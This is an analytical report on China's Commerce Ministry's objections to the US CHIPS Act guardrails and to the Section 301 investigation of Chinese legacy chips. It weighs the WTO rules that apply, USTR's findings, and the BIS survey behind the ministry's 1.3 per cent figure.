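# China's Ministry of Commerce on the US CHIPS Act and the Section 301 investigation of Chinese legacy chips

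## The two American measures and the trade rules they are judged by

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the country's foreign trade policy and represents it in trade disputes. Since 2022 it has objected to two American measures on semiconductors. The first, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 (the CHIPS Act), subsidises chipmaking in the United States and limits what recipients may build in China. The second is an investigation of China's chip industry under a statute known as Section 301. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency in charge of American trade negotiations, opened it in December 2024. The investigation mainly covers "legacy" chips, the older kinds used in cars, appliances, medical devices and industrial equipment.

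China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues statements on American trade measures, handles China's cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and opens trade investigations under Chinese law. When a WTO panel ruled against American clean-energy tax credits in January 2026, a ministry spokesperson praised the ruling as objective and impartial, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes WTO panel ruling in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). An anti-dumping investigation examines whether imports sell below their normal value and injure Chinese producers. An anti-discrimination investigation, under China's Foreign Trade Law, examines whether another country's measures discriminate against China. MOFCOM opened both kinds against the United States in 2025. It also administers countermeasures such as export controls, though a tariff commission under China's cabinet sets any extra duties.

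### The CHIPS Act and its guardrails

Congress appropriated $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act, according to *Section 301 and China* (2025), a brief by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Of that, $39 billion is for factories and equipment, $11 billion is for research, and the rest is for smaller defence, diplomatic and workforce funds. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies by mid-July 2026 and had paid out $13.1 billion by April. Little of the award money was for legacy chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that about a tenth of the money awarded by January 2025 was for current-generation and mature chips, and about four-fifths was for leading-edge logic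 and memory.

The headline sum excludes a tax credit, which began at 25 per cent of a chip plant's capital cost. In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent for projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

Congress attached conditions to the money, which officials call the guardrails. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the programme, supplied the numbers in September 2023 in a final rule, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). For ten years from the date of its award, a recipient and its corporate group may not enter into a "significant transaction" that materially expands chip manufacturing capacity in a "foreign country of concern". The term covers China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. In practice the limits work out like this:

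| Plant in a country of concern | What the recipient may do during the ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing plant, advanced chips | Keep running it and add up to 5 per cent to its capacity |
| Existing plant, legacy chips | Add just under 10 per cent |
| New plant, legacy chips | Build it, if at least 85 per cent of output by value ends up in final products used in that country's market |
| New plant, advanced chips | Not allowed |

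The percentages apply to the capacity that the award agreement records, and only growth from new cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space counts against them. NIST had first proposed to count equipment as well. Chipmakers objected that ordinary upgrades would then put them in breach, and NIST gave way on that point, while refusing to raise the 5 per cent. (The Congressional Research Service's 2025 brief has recipients barred from making chips more advanced than 28 nanometres in China for ten years. That is too strong, since existing advanced plants may carry on.)

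The 85 per cent test also drew objections from several companies, which argued that the threshold for "predominately" serving a market should be 50 per cent, or 70 at most. NIST kept the higher figure, arguing that a lower one could let American money indirectly support extra legacy production that might destabilise world markets. The test depends on where the finished product ends up rather than where the chip is first sold, so a chip that a Chinese factory buys and solders into a phone for export does not count towards the 85 per cent.

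A recipient must notify the Commerce Department before any such expansion, even if it believes an exception applies. If it carries out a prohibited expansion, it must repay its full award with interest. The Secretary can waive some or all of the repayment if the company signs and complies with an agreement that reduces the risk to national security.

Recipients also may not knowingly do joint research with, or license technology to, a "foreign entity of concern" where the technology raises national security concerns, and the penalty is again loss of the full award. Any company organised under Chinese law, or with its principal place of business in China, is such an entity. It cannot receive CHIPS money, and recipients may not use that money to buy goods or services from it, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

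The tax credit has its own expansion ban, for which the IRS (2024), the American tax authority, issued final regulations in October 2024. A company loses the whole credit if it significantly expands chip capacity in a country of concern within ten years. The tax credit statute names China, as The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions* shows, while the grant programme covers China through a cross-reference to a list of "covered nations" in defence law.

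The guardrails have changed little since 2023. The September text defined "material expansion" only for existing plants, which left it unclear whether a new factory counted. NIST's amendment to *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), published that December, settled this. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that NIST had already dropped a proposal to treat any deal worth $100,000 or more as "significant", after a complaint that the sum was far too low for this industry, and had chosen to define the term for each recipient instead. The wording of the ban and its two exceptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* was unchanged in June 2026, and NIST's guidance, last updated in October 2025, gives the same 5 and 10 per cent figures.

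The Trump administration has renegotiated many CHIPS Act awards, including Intel's. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel and released the company from most of its obligations, including project milestones and profit-sharing. But the limits on expansion in certain foreign countries and on joint research and licensing remained, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors.

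### What counts as a legacy chip

Engineers label each generation of chip technology, or "process node", in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a more advanced chip. Legacy, or mature-node, chips are about 28 nanometres and above, though some definitions start at 22. They made up 88 per cent of chips sold worldwide in 2023 and 40 per cent of sales by value, according to the Congressional Research Service.

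There is no single legal definition of a legacy chip. Under the guardrails, a logic chip is legacy if it belongs to the 28-nanometre generation or an older one and uses the older, flat transistor design. DRAM, a computer's working memory, is legacy if its half-pitch, a measure of feature size, is larger than 18 nanometres. NAND flash, used for storage, is legacy if it has fewer than 128 layers. Chips with advanced three-dimensional packaging are not legacy, whatever their generation. The guardrails also exclude several types that NIST classes as critical to national security, including radiation-hardened chips and wide-bandgap chips, which tolerate high voltages and temperatures.

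The definitions of "legacy" differ widely in how they treat silicon carbide, a wide-bandgap material used in electric vehicles and radar. The guardrails do not class silicon carbide chips as legacy, but USTR included silicon carbide substrates and wafers when it opened its investigation of legacy chips. Chinese industrial policy treats both silicon carbide and 28-nanometre technology as advanced. Two figures for "legacy" capacity are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

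### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets USTR investigate a foreign government's practices and respond with trade restrictions, without a vote in Congress. USTR opened the chip case on 23 December 2024 and requested consultations with the Chinese government, as the law requires. It took written comments from 6 January to 5 February 2025 and held a public hearing on 11 March, according to the case calendar in USTR's *Section 301*. USTR generally has twelve months from opening a case to reach a determination. It must also seek a negotiated settlement, and if that fails, it can impose duties or other import restrictions, suspend trade concessions, restrict licences for access to the American market, or conclude a binding agreement in which the other government drops the practice or pays compensation.

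The law in principle requires USTR to act if it finds that a foreign government has violated a trade agreement or done something "unjustifiable" that burdens US commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2023). USTR can choose whether to act if a practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce. Under the statute, a practice can be "unreasonable" because it is unfair and inequitable, even if it violates no international legal right of the United States. When USTR calls a practice "actionable" because it is unreasonable, it has applied an American standard of fairness and has not found, or needed to find, that China broke a WTO rule.

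From the founding of the WTO in 1995 until the first Trump administration, USTR used Section 301 mainly to build cases that it then took to the WTO (Schwarzenberg, *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, 2020). That changed with an investigation of Chinese technology practices that began in August 2017. USTR found several of the practices unreasonable or discriminatory in March 2018, and tariffs followed (Congressional Research Service, *Section 301 Tariffs on Goods from China*, 2022).

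### The WTO rules

The United States and China are both WTO members, and most of the relevant rules are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The most-favoured-nation rule bars a member from treating another member's goods worse than like goods from any other country. An extra tariff on only one country's goods departs from that rule on its face and needs a justification. Members have also agreed to maximum tariff rates, and an extra duty can exceed them.

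Under the national treatment rule, once imports have crossed the border, a member may not treat them worse than like domestic goods. The GATT makes an exception for subsidies that a government pays exclusively to domestic producers, so a state may help fund its own factories. But it risks breaching the rule if it ties the money to the purchase of local goods. For example, China brought a case against the clean-energy tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act, which included a bonus for domestic content. As Zhou (2026) explains in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, the panel found a breach of national treatment and of the WTO agreements on investment measures and on subsidies.

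The subsidies agreement sorts subsidies by their conditions and effects. It prohibits those that depend on export performance or on the use of domestic over imported goods. Most other subsidies to particular companies or industries are "actionable", meaning that a government may grant them but another member may challenge them if it can show harm to its interests, such as injury to its industry or lost sales in a third market. This use of the term is unrelated to Section 301. The harmed country can complain to the WTO, or it can run its own investigation and impose a countervailing duty, an import duty that offsets the subsidy. A third class, which protected some research funding from challenge, lapsed at the end of 1999.

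A WTO member that has broken one of the GATT's rules may still invoke the security exception in Article XXI, which allows action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article lists the circumstances covered, including trade in goods that supply a military and an "emergency in international relations". How much discretion the word "considers" gives the member is contested. In the tax credit case, the United States defended a rule that shut "foreign entities of concern" out of the supply chain for subsidised electric cars. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025) described such security action as every member's right and even its responsibility. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review whether the listed circumstances exist.

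Finally, a member that believes another has broken WTO rules must take the complaint to the WTO's dispute system and may not declare the breach and punish it alone. Section 301 fits poorly with this duty, because a practice that is merely "unreasonable" may breach no WTO rule, which leaves a panel nothing to decide. A member can still challenge the retaliation, however. Brazil, which faces additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent after two Section 301 investigations, argues that the duties violate both the GATT and the rules on dispute settlement. The United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

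### Why a ruling may settle nothing

A panel's report does not bind anyone until the WTO's members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt it. Adoption is normally almost automatic, since only a consensus against the report can stop it. If either party appeals, however, adoption has to wait for the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and has none. The United States has blocked every appointment for years. On 24 November 2026 it turned down a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats, the 102nd such attempt. It objects that the Appellate Body used to create rights and obligations that are not in the agreements, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) date the loss of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019.

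The losing side can therefore stop a ruling by appealing it, as the United States did after China won its case against the clean-energy credits. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the measures by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed in February, so the October deadline never bound it. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the chair took the panel's report off the agenda of the meeting that was due to adopt it, and that the United States used the same meeting to block new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes the ruling as stuck in a legal void.

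Any member, including China, can do the same. China and some other members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined that arrangement. In a dispute between the two countries, a complainant can win before a panel and still never obtain the WTO's authorisation to retaliate, because that requires an adopted report.

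## The charge that the CHIPS Act discriminates against China

### What the ministry said

MOFCOM first objected to the CHIPS Act on 29 July 2022, just after Congress passed it. The ministry called the law a typical "differentiated" industrial policy and complained that some provisions restrict companies' normal trade and investment in China, according to Xinhua's *US chips bill will disrupt global trade* (2022). But it treated the WTO rules as a standard for carrying out the law, which left open the possibility that Washington might comply. It also promised "strong measures" when necessary.

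By 18 August President Biden had signed the act, and the ministry's spokesperson, Shu Jueting, went further than the ministry had in July. She said that some provisions were "obviously discriminatory" and seriously violated international trade rules, and that China firmly opposed them, as Zhong (2022) reported in *Commerce Ministry speaks out against US export controls*. She did not name a specific rule. She repeated the word "differentiated", the threat of action and the line that the law should follow WTO rules, all from July. *China strongly opposes U.S. chips bill*, published by SHINE, also quotes the WTO line from the August briefing. That line fits poorly with her claim that the law already broke the rules.

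MOFCOM said less about the 2023 guardrail rules than one might expect. The US Commerce Department proposed them on 21 March. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, called them protectionist "sci-tech blockade measures" but referred specific questions to the "competent authorities", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on March 22, 2023* (2023). On trade, that would normally mean MOFCOM. But MOFCOM's transcript (2023) of Shu's briefing on 23 March contains no question or comment about the guardrails, though she criticised American tariffs and the reported plan to force a sale of TikTok. When the final rule came out in September, the state newspaper attacked it in an editorial, China Daily's *Chip 'guardrails' guarantee US companies will be collateral damage* (2023), but MOFCOM appears to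 have made no public statement of its own.

On 21 March 2024, a reporter asked the ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, about planned awards to Intel, Samsung and TSMC. He said that the United States had stretched the concept of national security and that the act's provisions were "forcing companies to choose the U.S. over China", according to MOFCOM's transcript, *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (March 21, 2024)* (2024). This description of the guardrails was blunter than anything the ministry had said in 2022. But he made no threat in that answer, and ended it by inviting the world's semiconductor companies to invest in China. He did promise "necessary measures" later in the briefing, when asked about possible sanctions on chip companies linked to Huawei.

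Most of the hardening therefore took place within three weeks in the summer of 2022, when the ministry moved from asking for compliance to alleging a breach. After that the legal charge barely changed. (Small shifts in wording are not worth much here. The ministry's English has the provisions "run counter to" trade rules in March 2024, while The Asia Business Daily's *China Criticizes US 'Massive Subsidies to Samsung, Intel, TSMC' as "Clear Discrimination"* translates the same remark as "seriously violates".)

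### Distortion and discrimination

He's answer combined two complaints in one sentence: that the United States gives its chip industry huge subsidies, and that it makes companies turn away from China. A government could do either without the other, and the two complaints require different evidence.

China's delegation at the WTO has complained about the size of the subsidies more forcefully than the ministry's spokespeople have. On 25 October 2022 the delegation told the subsidies committee that companies anticipating American money had cancelled or paused projects in other countries and might redirect them to the United States, as Kanth (2022), in *WTO*, reported. If so, the subsidies were moving factories rather than adding to the world's supply. A month later China put the act's support at $78 billion, over 50 per cent more than the 21 largest chip firms had received from governments between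 2014 and 2018 on OECD figures, according to Kanth (2022), in *Trade*. This comparison is rough because it sets a forecast for a whole national programme against past support for a fixed list of companies. Kanth's account of the October statement includes no example of a project that moved.

China's best argument here may be that the United States is inconsistent. In January 2020 the United States and two other WTO members proposed that "excessively large" subsidies should count as harmful unless the government paying them could prove otherwise. On 29 April 2025 China pointed out in the subsidies committee that the Commerce Department had awarded $7.86 billion to a single American chip company by November 2024 (Kanth 2025, in *Trade*). The proposal never became a WTO rule, so the inconsistency does not make the award unlawful, but it makes it awkward for Washington to say that its own large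 chip subsidies are harmless.

The complaint about discrimination does not depend on the size of the subsidies. A company that takes CHIPS money may expand freely in Malaysia or Germany, but not in China. The limit covers plants that never received American money, and chips for washing machines as well as advanced processors. It also applies to Korean and Taiwanese recipients. In April 2025 China called these terms "non-market-based conditions" that keep companies from investing according to market signals. This description is fair, because the guardrails are meant to change where companies invest. The two governments disagree about whether a state may attach such terms to its own money.

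### The American defence

The basic American argument is that taxpayers should not help to build chip capacity in a strategic rival. *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Final Rule on Implementation of CHIPS Act* (2023), from the industry association SEMI, lists among the rule's aims keeping CHIPS money from benefiting foreign entities of concern and aligning the guardrails with export controls. The concern about taxpayers' money helps explain why the limits extend beyond the subsidised factory. A grant for a plant in Texas frees up the company's own cash for a plant in Xi'an, so a rule that covered only the grant money would achieve little.

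Companies are also free not to apply. CSIS's *"Guardrails" on CHIPS Act Funding to Restrict Investments in China* (2023) warns that the terms might discourage companies from taking part, a concern that makes sense only if participation is voluntary. Still, a company can face considerable pressure to apply when its competitors are taking billions. Ebrahimi, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the guardrails as a way for Washington to bind domestic and foreign companies to its security agenda without first assembling a coalition behind export controls. He considers this an innovative policy tool, while MOFCOM objects to nearly the same thing.

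The claim that companies must choose between the two countries is weaker. Samsung and SK hynix both had large memory plants in China and much to lose from strict limits. Korean industry officials were relieved that the draft did not ban increases in output through technology upgrades at those plants, as Baek (2023) reported in *Samsung, SK avoid worst-case scenario as US 'guardrails' are less stringent*. They still wanted looser limits and urged their government to keep negotiating, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung, SK breathe tentative sigh of relief over US chip subsidy rules* (2023). He Yadong's claim holds for a company that wants to build a new advanced plant in China, but a company with an existing plant can take the money and keep the plant, within limits on its growth.

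At the WTO in October 2022, the United States said the act does not tax or regulate domestic products differently from others. According to Kanth, it added that security-based limits on "which entities can receive government support" are not discriminatory. This addresses a complaint that Chinese companies cannot get grants, but does not fully address the complaint about the guardrails, which limit what a Korean or American recipient may build in China. By April 2025 the American tone had changed, and the delegation said it would not apologise for protecting its supply chains against "a problem of China's making".

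### Which WTO rule could the act break?

The grants look fairly safe because they go to companies for production in the United States, whoever owns them, and so fit the GATT's exception for subsidies to domestic producers, Article III:8(b). The tax credit is less obviously a "payment", but it depends on where the plant is, not on whose goods the plant buys. In *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, Galbraith and Wu (2026), lawyers at Slaughter and May, similarly write that governments may subsidise clean energy but may not make the money conditional on domestic sourcing. By the same logic, Washington may pay Intel to build a factory in Ohio but may not pay it extra for choosing American steel.

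In October 2022, China told the subsidies committee that the criteria for a "critical manufacturing industry" in Section 103 of the act contain domestic content requirements, and that incentives awarded on those criteria would be prohibited subsidies. This would be China's strongest claim if it could prove it, because a complainant doesn't have to show harm from a prohibited subsidy. But as China described it, the provision sets criteria for officials to consider when they award money, whereas the Inflation Reduction Act, the clean-energy law that China did challenge, set percentages of American content that a project had to reach.

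China might have a stronger complaint against the ban on spending CHIPS money on goods from Chinese companies. Recipients may buy Dutch or Japanese equipment, so the ban does not favour American goods, and China would have to base its complaint on most-favoured-nation treatment. The ban also depends on who the supplier is rather than where the goods were made, so China would have to show that it disadvantages Chinese goods in practice.

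If the subsidies are merely actionable, China has to prove adverse effects. It has alleged "serious prejudice", the legal term for harm such as losing export sales in a third country. But in October 2022 it could say only that the incentives "could" cause this, because the US Commerce Department had not yet made an award. The awards since then have gone mostly to leading-edge chips, while China's exports are strongest in mature ones, so lost Chinese sales would be hard to trace to the subsidies.

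The guardrails are even harder to bring under WTO law, because the GATT governs the treatment of goods and the guardrails limit where a company may add capacity. China relied on the most-favoured-nation rule, which protects goods "destined for" another member as well as goods that come from it. It said the conditions would "very likely" lead to worse treatment of chips bound for the listed countries. But the guardrails do not stop a recipient from shipping chips to China from Arizona or Korea. (Export controls can, but they are a separate measure.) China also cited Article XI of the GATT, which generally bans quantitative restrictions on imports and exports. The 5 per cent cap is quantitative, but it restricts the growth of a factory in China rather than US imports or exports.

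The remaining possible basis for China's claim is the WTO's agreement on investment measures, but it is weaker than it sounds. The agreement applies only to measures related to trade in goods, and it bars those that breach national treatment or the ban on quantitative restrictions. Naidu recounts that China invoked it in April 2026 against a draft European law, the Industrial Accelerator Act, that would tie public support to inputs made in the EU. The guardrails have no such origin requirement. They come closest to regulating goods in the 85 per cent test, which discourages a recipient from using a new legacy plant in China to make chips that end up in exported products. A lawyer could try to base a claim of restricted trade on that test, but the claim would be novel. On China's arguments so far, the guardrails discriminate, in the ordinary sense of the word, against China as a place to invest,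 but they do not clearly breach a WTO agreement.

If a panel disagrees, the United States could invoke the security exception. Galbraith and Wu think the failure of another defence in the clean-energy case may lead governments to invoke it, since panels defer to states considerably more under the security exception. Naidu, of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warns that if each state can judge for itself when the exception applies, powerful countries will gain immunity for their industrial policies that weaker ones cannot claim. Even under a deferential standard, the exception seems to suit the limits on advanced chips better than those on chips for household appliances.

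In the clean-energy case, China challenged the electric car credit's ban on foreign entities of concern in the supply chain, and USTR (2025) defended the ban on security grounds. The ban is the closest parallel to the guardrails that has come before a WTO panel. The panel made no finding on it because China withdrew its claims about the credit on 3 October 2025, after Congress had ended the credit.

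### The cases China did bring

On 12 December 2022 China requested WTO consultations over American export controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (DS615). Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reported that MOFCOM called legal action "a necessary way to address our concerns". Export controls stop goods from reaching China, so the GATT's rules on exports cover them much more clearly than they cover the guardrails. But the security exception is also a direct obstacle to China's case. When Taiwan asked to join the consultations in January 2023, the United States replied in a letter published by USTR that WTO members cannot submit issues of national security to the dispute system. The case does not appear to have moved past consultations, and no panel has ruled on it.

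The ministry handled the Inflation Reduction Act differently almost from the start, identifying a condition in the law and the rules it might break. On 22 September 2022, five weeks after her attack on the CHIPS Act, Shu said that the newer law's electric car subsidies required assembly in North America and allegedly violated both most-favoured-nation and national treatment, according to MOFCOM's transcript (2022). In November, China's delegation went through nine of the law's tax credits at the WTO. Shu then described a challenge to the law as an exercise of China's rights as a WTO member, as reported in Global Times' *US' inflation reduction law suspected of breaching WTO rules* (2022).

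China filed that case, DS623, on 26 March 2024, five days after He Yadong accused Washington of discriminating through its chip subsidies. The filing covered clean vehicle and renewable energy credits, as USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* records, but not the CHIPS Act.

The measure the panel ruled against was a bonus of ten percentage points on the clean-energy credits. To earn it, a project had to use only American structural steel and iron, plus a share of American components that rises from 40 to 55 per cent. The United States did not contest that this broke the rules, but argued that the bonus was necessary to protect public morals from Chinese conduct such as forced labour and theft. Galbraith and Wu explain that the panel accepted forced labour and theft as moral concerns but did not believe the bonus was designed to deal with them. American officials had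 promoted the law on economic grounds. A project built with Chinese steel could still receive the basic credit, and a project built with steel from an American ally also lost the bonus.

The CHIPS Act appears in the panel's report only as evidence. China cited it, along with executive orders on energy and AI "dominance", to show that the United States also intervenes in markets. According to Naidu, the panel agreed that this "cast doubt" on a general American moral objection to non-market conduct. This partly supports MOFCOM's charge of double standards, but it is not a finding that the CHIPS Act breaks any rule.

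The ministry won, but the ruling is not binding because the United States appealed it. USTR (2026) treats the ruling as proof that WTO rules are "inadequate" to deal with Chinese excess capacity.

China has never brought a WTO case against the CHIPS Act, and the ministry has not explained why. The paralysis of the Appellate Body cannot be the whole reason, because it did not deter China from challenging the Inflation Reduction Act (DS623). Svetlicinii (2026), a law professor at the University of Macau writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives four reasons for that challenge: the law discriminates directly against Chinese products, it threatens China's strong position in clean technology, China regards it as hidden protectionism, and China uses WTO litigation to show support for the trading system. The last two reasons would equally justify a case against the CHIPS Act, but the first two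 mostly would not, because the guardrails do not target Chinese goods and China has no comparable lead in advanced chips to defend.

Another possible deterrent, though the ministry has never acknowledged it, is that a claim of serious prejudice would invite other countries to apply the same test to China's own support for its chipmakers. When China raised the CHIPS Act in the subsidies committee in October 2022, the United States responded by accusing Beijing of failing to disclose its subsidies, and the European Union, Japan, Britain and Australia backed the United States.

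## The dispute over the Section 301 investigation

MOFCOM replied on 23 December 2024, the day USTR opened its chip investigation, and used the CHIPS Act to argue against it. The ministry said it was "clearly contradictory" for Washington to play up a Chinese threat when the United States heavily subsidises its own chipmakers and American companies hold nearly half of the world market. *MOC asks US to drop its chip probe* (Zhong, 2024) reports that the ministry called the probe unilateral and protectionist and said it would hurt American businesses and consumers. The ministry added that Chinese chips had only 1.3 per cent of the American market, by the US Commerce Department's own account, and that China sold far fewer chips to the United States than it bought from there. Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. investigation into Chinese semiconductor industry* (2024) reports the same points. Futu's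 *The spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce commented on the USA's initiation*, a longer, machine-translated text on an investors' news site, adds the legal argument that the WTO had already ruled against earlier Section 301 tariffs on China.

The claim that American companies have half the world chip market does little to answer USTR's question, which was who manufactures older kinds of chips and where. That figure counts American companies' sales of every kind of chip, including those they design in the United States and have made in Taiwan.

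### What USTR found

USTR published its findings a year later in its *Notice of Action* (2025). It said that Chinese central and local authorities had issued more than 100 industrial plans dealing with semiconductors over 25 years, containing over 300 qualitative targets and 170 numerical ones. The last market-share target China made public was 56 per cent of sales abroad and 80 per cent at home. The Congressional Research Service also reports the domestic figure, as a goal for 2030, but not the foreign one.

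USTR gave three reasons for calling this conduct "unreasonable". First, it said that Chinese companies, including private ones, have little freedom to ignore the plans, and that the state steers money, technology and market access towards them. Second, it argued that a market-share target is inherently a plan to displace foreign firms, since Chinese firms can meet it only by taking their share. Third, it cited the risk of dependence on China. China has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which USTR took as evidence that it would use a dominant position in chips the same way.

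The argument about targets is arithmetically sound, though in a growing market a foreign company can lose share and still sell more chips every year. The argument about dependence has a real precedent, but that precedent concerns minerals, where China's position is much stronger than it is in chips. The notice offers little support for its claim of a burden on American commerce. USTR alleged lost sales, chronic underinvestment and risks to economic security, but it did not estimate the lost sales or give a total for the subsidies.

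### Subsidies and capacity on both sides

The Congressional Research Service puts announced Chinese state funding for chips at over $150 billion. The service works for Congress, so it is independent of USTR but still part of the US government. Its total is nearly three times the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act. China's own delegation valued the act's support at $78 billion in 2022, which is about half the Chinese total.

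Neither ratio is very reliable. Announced money may differ from money spent, and the Chinese total appears to cover a longer period, since the plans behind it date from 2014. That total may also leave out much of China's support. The American chip industry's trade association lists below-market loans from state banks, cheap electricity and water, and free or discounted land among the forms of Chinese support (SIA, 2025), and governments seldom announce totals for those. The American figure of $52.7 billion leaves out the tax credit, which has no fixed cap. The ministry is right that both governments subsidise chips on a very large scale, but little of the American money went to the older chips in which China is expanding.

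That expansion is easier to measure:

| China's share of | Period | Share | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| World mature-node capacity | 2015 | 20 per cent | SIA |
| World mature-node capacity | 2023 | 35 per cent | SIA |
| The market for 28 to 65 nanometre chips | 2020 to 2023 | 18 rising to 31.5 per cent | IC Insights, via the Congressional Research Service |
| World mature-node output | 2024 | 34 per cent | TrendForce, via the Congressional Research Service |
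| World mature-node output | 2030, projected | Over 38 per cent | IDC, via the Congressional Research Service |

The first two shares follow from SIA's estimates of monthly output capacity. Between 2015 and 2023, China's capacity rose from 1.2 million to 3.0 million wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made), while the world's rose from 6 million to 8.5 million. The Congressional Research Service reports the same 41.6 per cent growth in world capacity but dates it to 2020–2023. SIA's dates are more likely to be right, because its wafer figures produce that percentage. The dates matter for the argument because 41.6 per cent growth in three years would look much more like a flood than the same growth over eight.

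In *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation; Hearing; and Request for Public Comments* (2024), the notice that opened the case, USTR forecast that China would have about half of the world's capacity for "foundational" logic chips by 2029, a higher share than the table shows. The two forecasts need not conflict, because USTR's covers only logic chips and assumes that companies build the plants they have announced. Under either forecast, China would be the largest single producer or close to it.

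### What the 1.3 per cent measures

The ministry's best-known statistic comes from the *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* (BIS, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, released the report on 6 December 2024, 17 days before USTR opened its case.

BIS had surveyed 97 companies that put chips into their products, including makers of cars, medical devices, aircraft and consumer goods. Together they had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue and used an estimated $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales. BIS estimated that foundries (contract chipmakers) owned by Chinese companies and operating in China had made 1.3 per cent of those chips by value.

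The figure is real, but it describes the chips in the products of 97 companies, wherever they sell them, rather than a share of "the US market". It excludes chips made in China at plants owned by Samsung, TSMC or Texas Instruments. It presumably also excludes the chips in a television that a Chinese brand ships to an American shop, because BIS surveyed American industry. The denominator appears to be the companies' total spending on chips, including expensive advanced processors, which makes any supplier of cheap chips look small. By number of chips, the Chinese foundries' share was 2.8 per cent.

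In the same survey, products that brought in 66 per cent of the companies' sales contained, or probably contained, at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. Counting foreign-owned plants in China raises that figure to 84 per cent. The average car in the survey had over 1,700 chips, so even a share below 3 per cent can mean dozens of Chinese chips in one vehicle. BIS called the use of Chinese chips "pervasive" but "shallow", and the ministry quoted only the evidence that it is shallow.

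About 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, 38 per cent said that they did, and only 17 per cent could rule it out. A chip's origin can be hard to trace because manufacturers often buy through distributors, and the firm whose name is on the chip may have paid another firm to make it.

The survey provides little evidence that the true share is much higher than 1.3 per cent. Companies with full confidence in their data reported 1.6 per cent, those with fairly high confidence 0.7 per cent, and the less certain ones, as a group, 1.1 per cent. BIS did not think the products of unknown content could change the total much. A bigger weakness is that three large companies accounted for 80 per cent of the estimated Chinese chips, so an error by one of them could change the result. Even if the true share were twice the estimate,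 it would still be under 3 per cent by value.

The survey also undercuts the ministry's comparison of exports and imports. China bought about $9.6 billion of chips from the United States in the first ten months of 2024, roughly 46 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data in The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The ministry gave no figure for sales in the other direction, but its claim that they are far smaller is plausible. However, direct sales are a poor measure of how much the United States uses Chinese-made chips. BIS found that virtually all the Chinese-made chips in the surveyed products came from American or European designers that had hired Chinese foundries to make them. Many such chips enter the United States inside finished goods, which trade statistics record as car parts or washing machines,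 for example. The bilateral comparison also leaves out China's sales to other countries. China's chip exports worldwide reached $159 billion in 2024, up from $84.6 billion in 2018, according to Silicon UK's *China Chip Imports Surge Ahead Of New Export Controls*.

### Does a small share today answer a claim about tomorrow?

USTR's case is mostly about the future market, and a low share in 2024 cannot refute a forecast for 2029. A company deciding whether to build a mature-node plant in Texas has to estimate chip prices over the following decade. If it expects subsidised Chinese plants to keep prices low, it may not build, which would harm US chipmaking before many Chinese chips have arrived.

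The BIS report, which also covered 22 chip suppliers, provides some evidence of this. Where the suppliers could compare prices, the Chinese foundry was cheaper for 72 per cent of wafers, and the median discount was 10 per cent. Several suppliers said that Chinese expansion was starting to push prices down. The suppliers said no other foundry was available for 31 per cent of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them. One company knew of no cost-effective American foundry with enough capacity at 22 or 40 nanometres.

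A 10 per cent discount does not by itself prove predatory pricing, and the survey did not establish how much of it came from subsidies and how much from lower costs. Chips from Chinese foundries made up less than 2 per cent of the suppliers' chip sales, and only a third of those chips had no alternative source. The suppliers were worried about relying on China and were planning accordingly. Only 32 per cent expected to use Chinese foundries more by 2032, while 77 per cent expected to use more foundry capacity worldwide.

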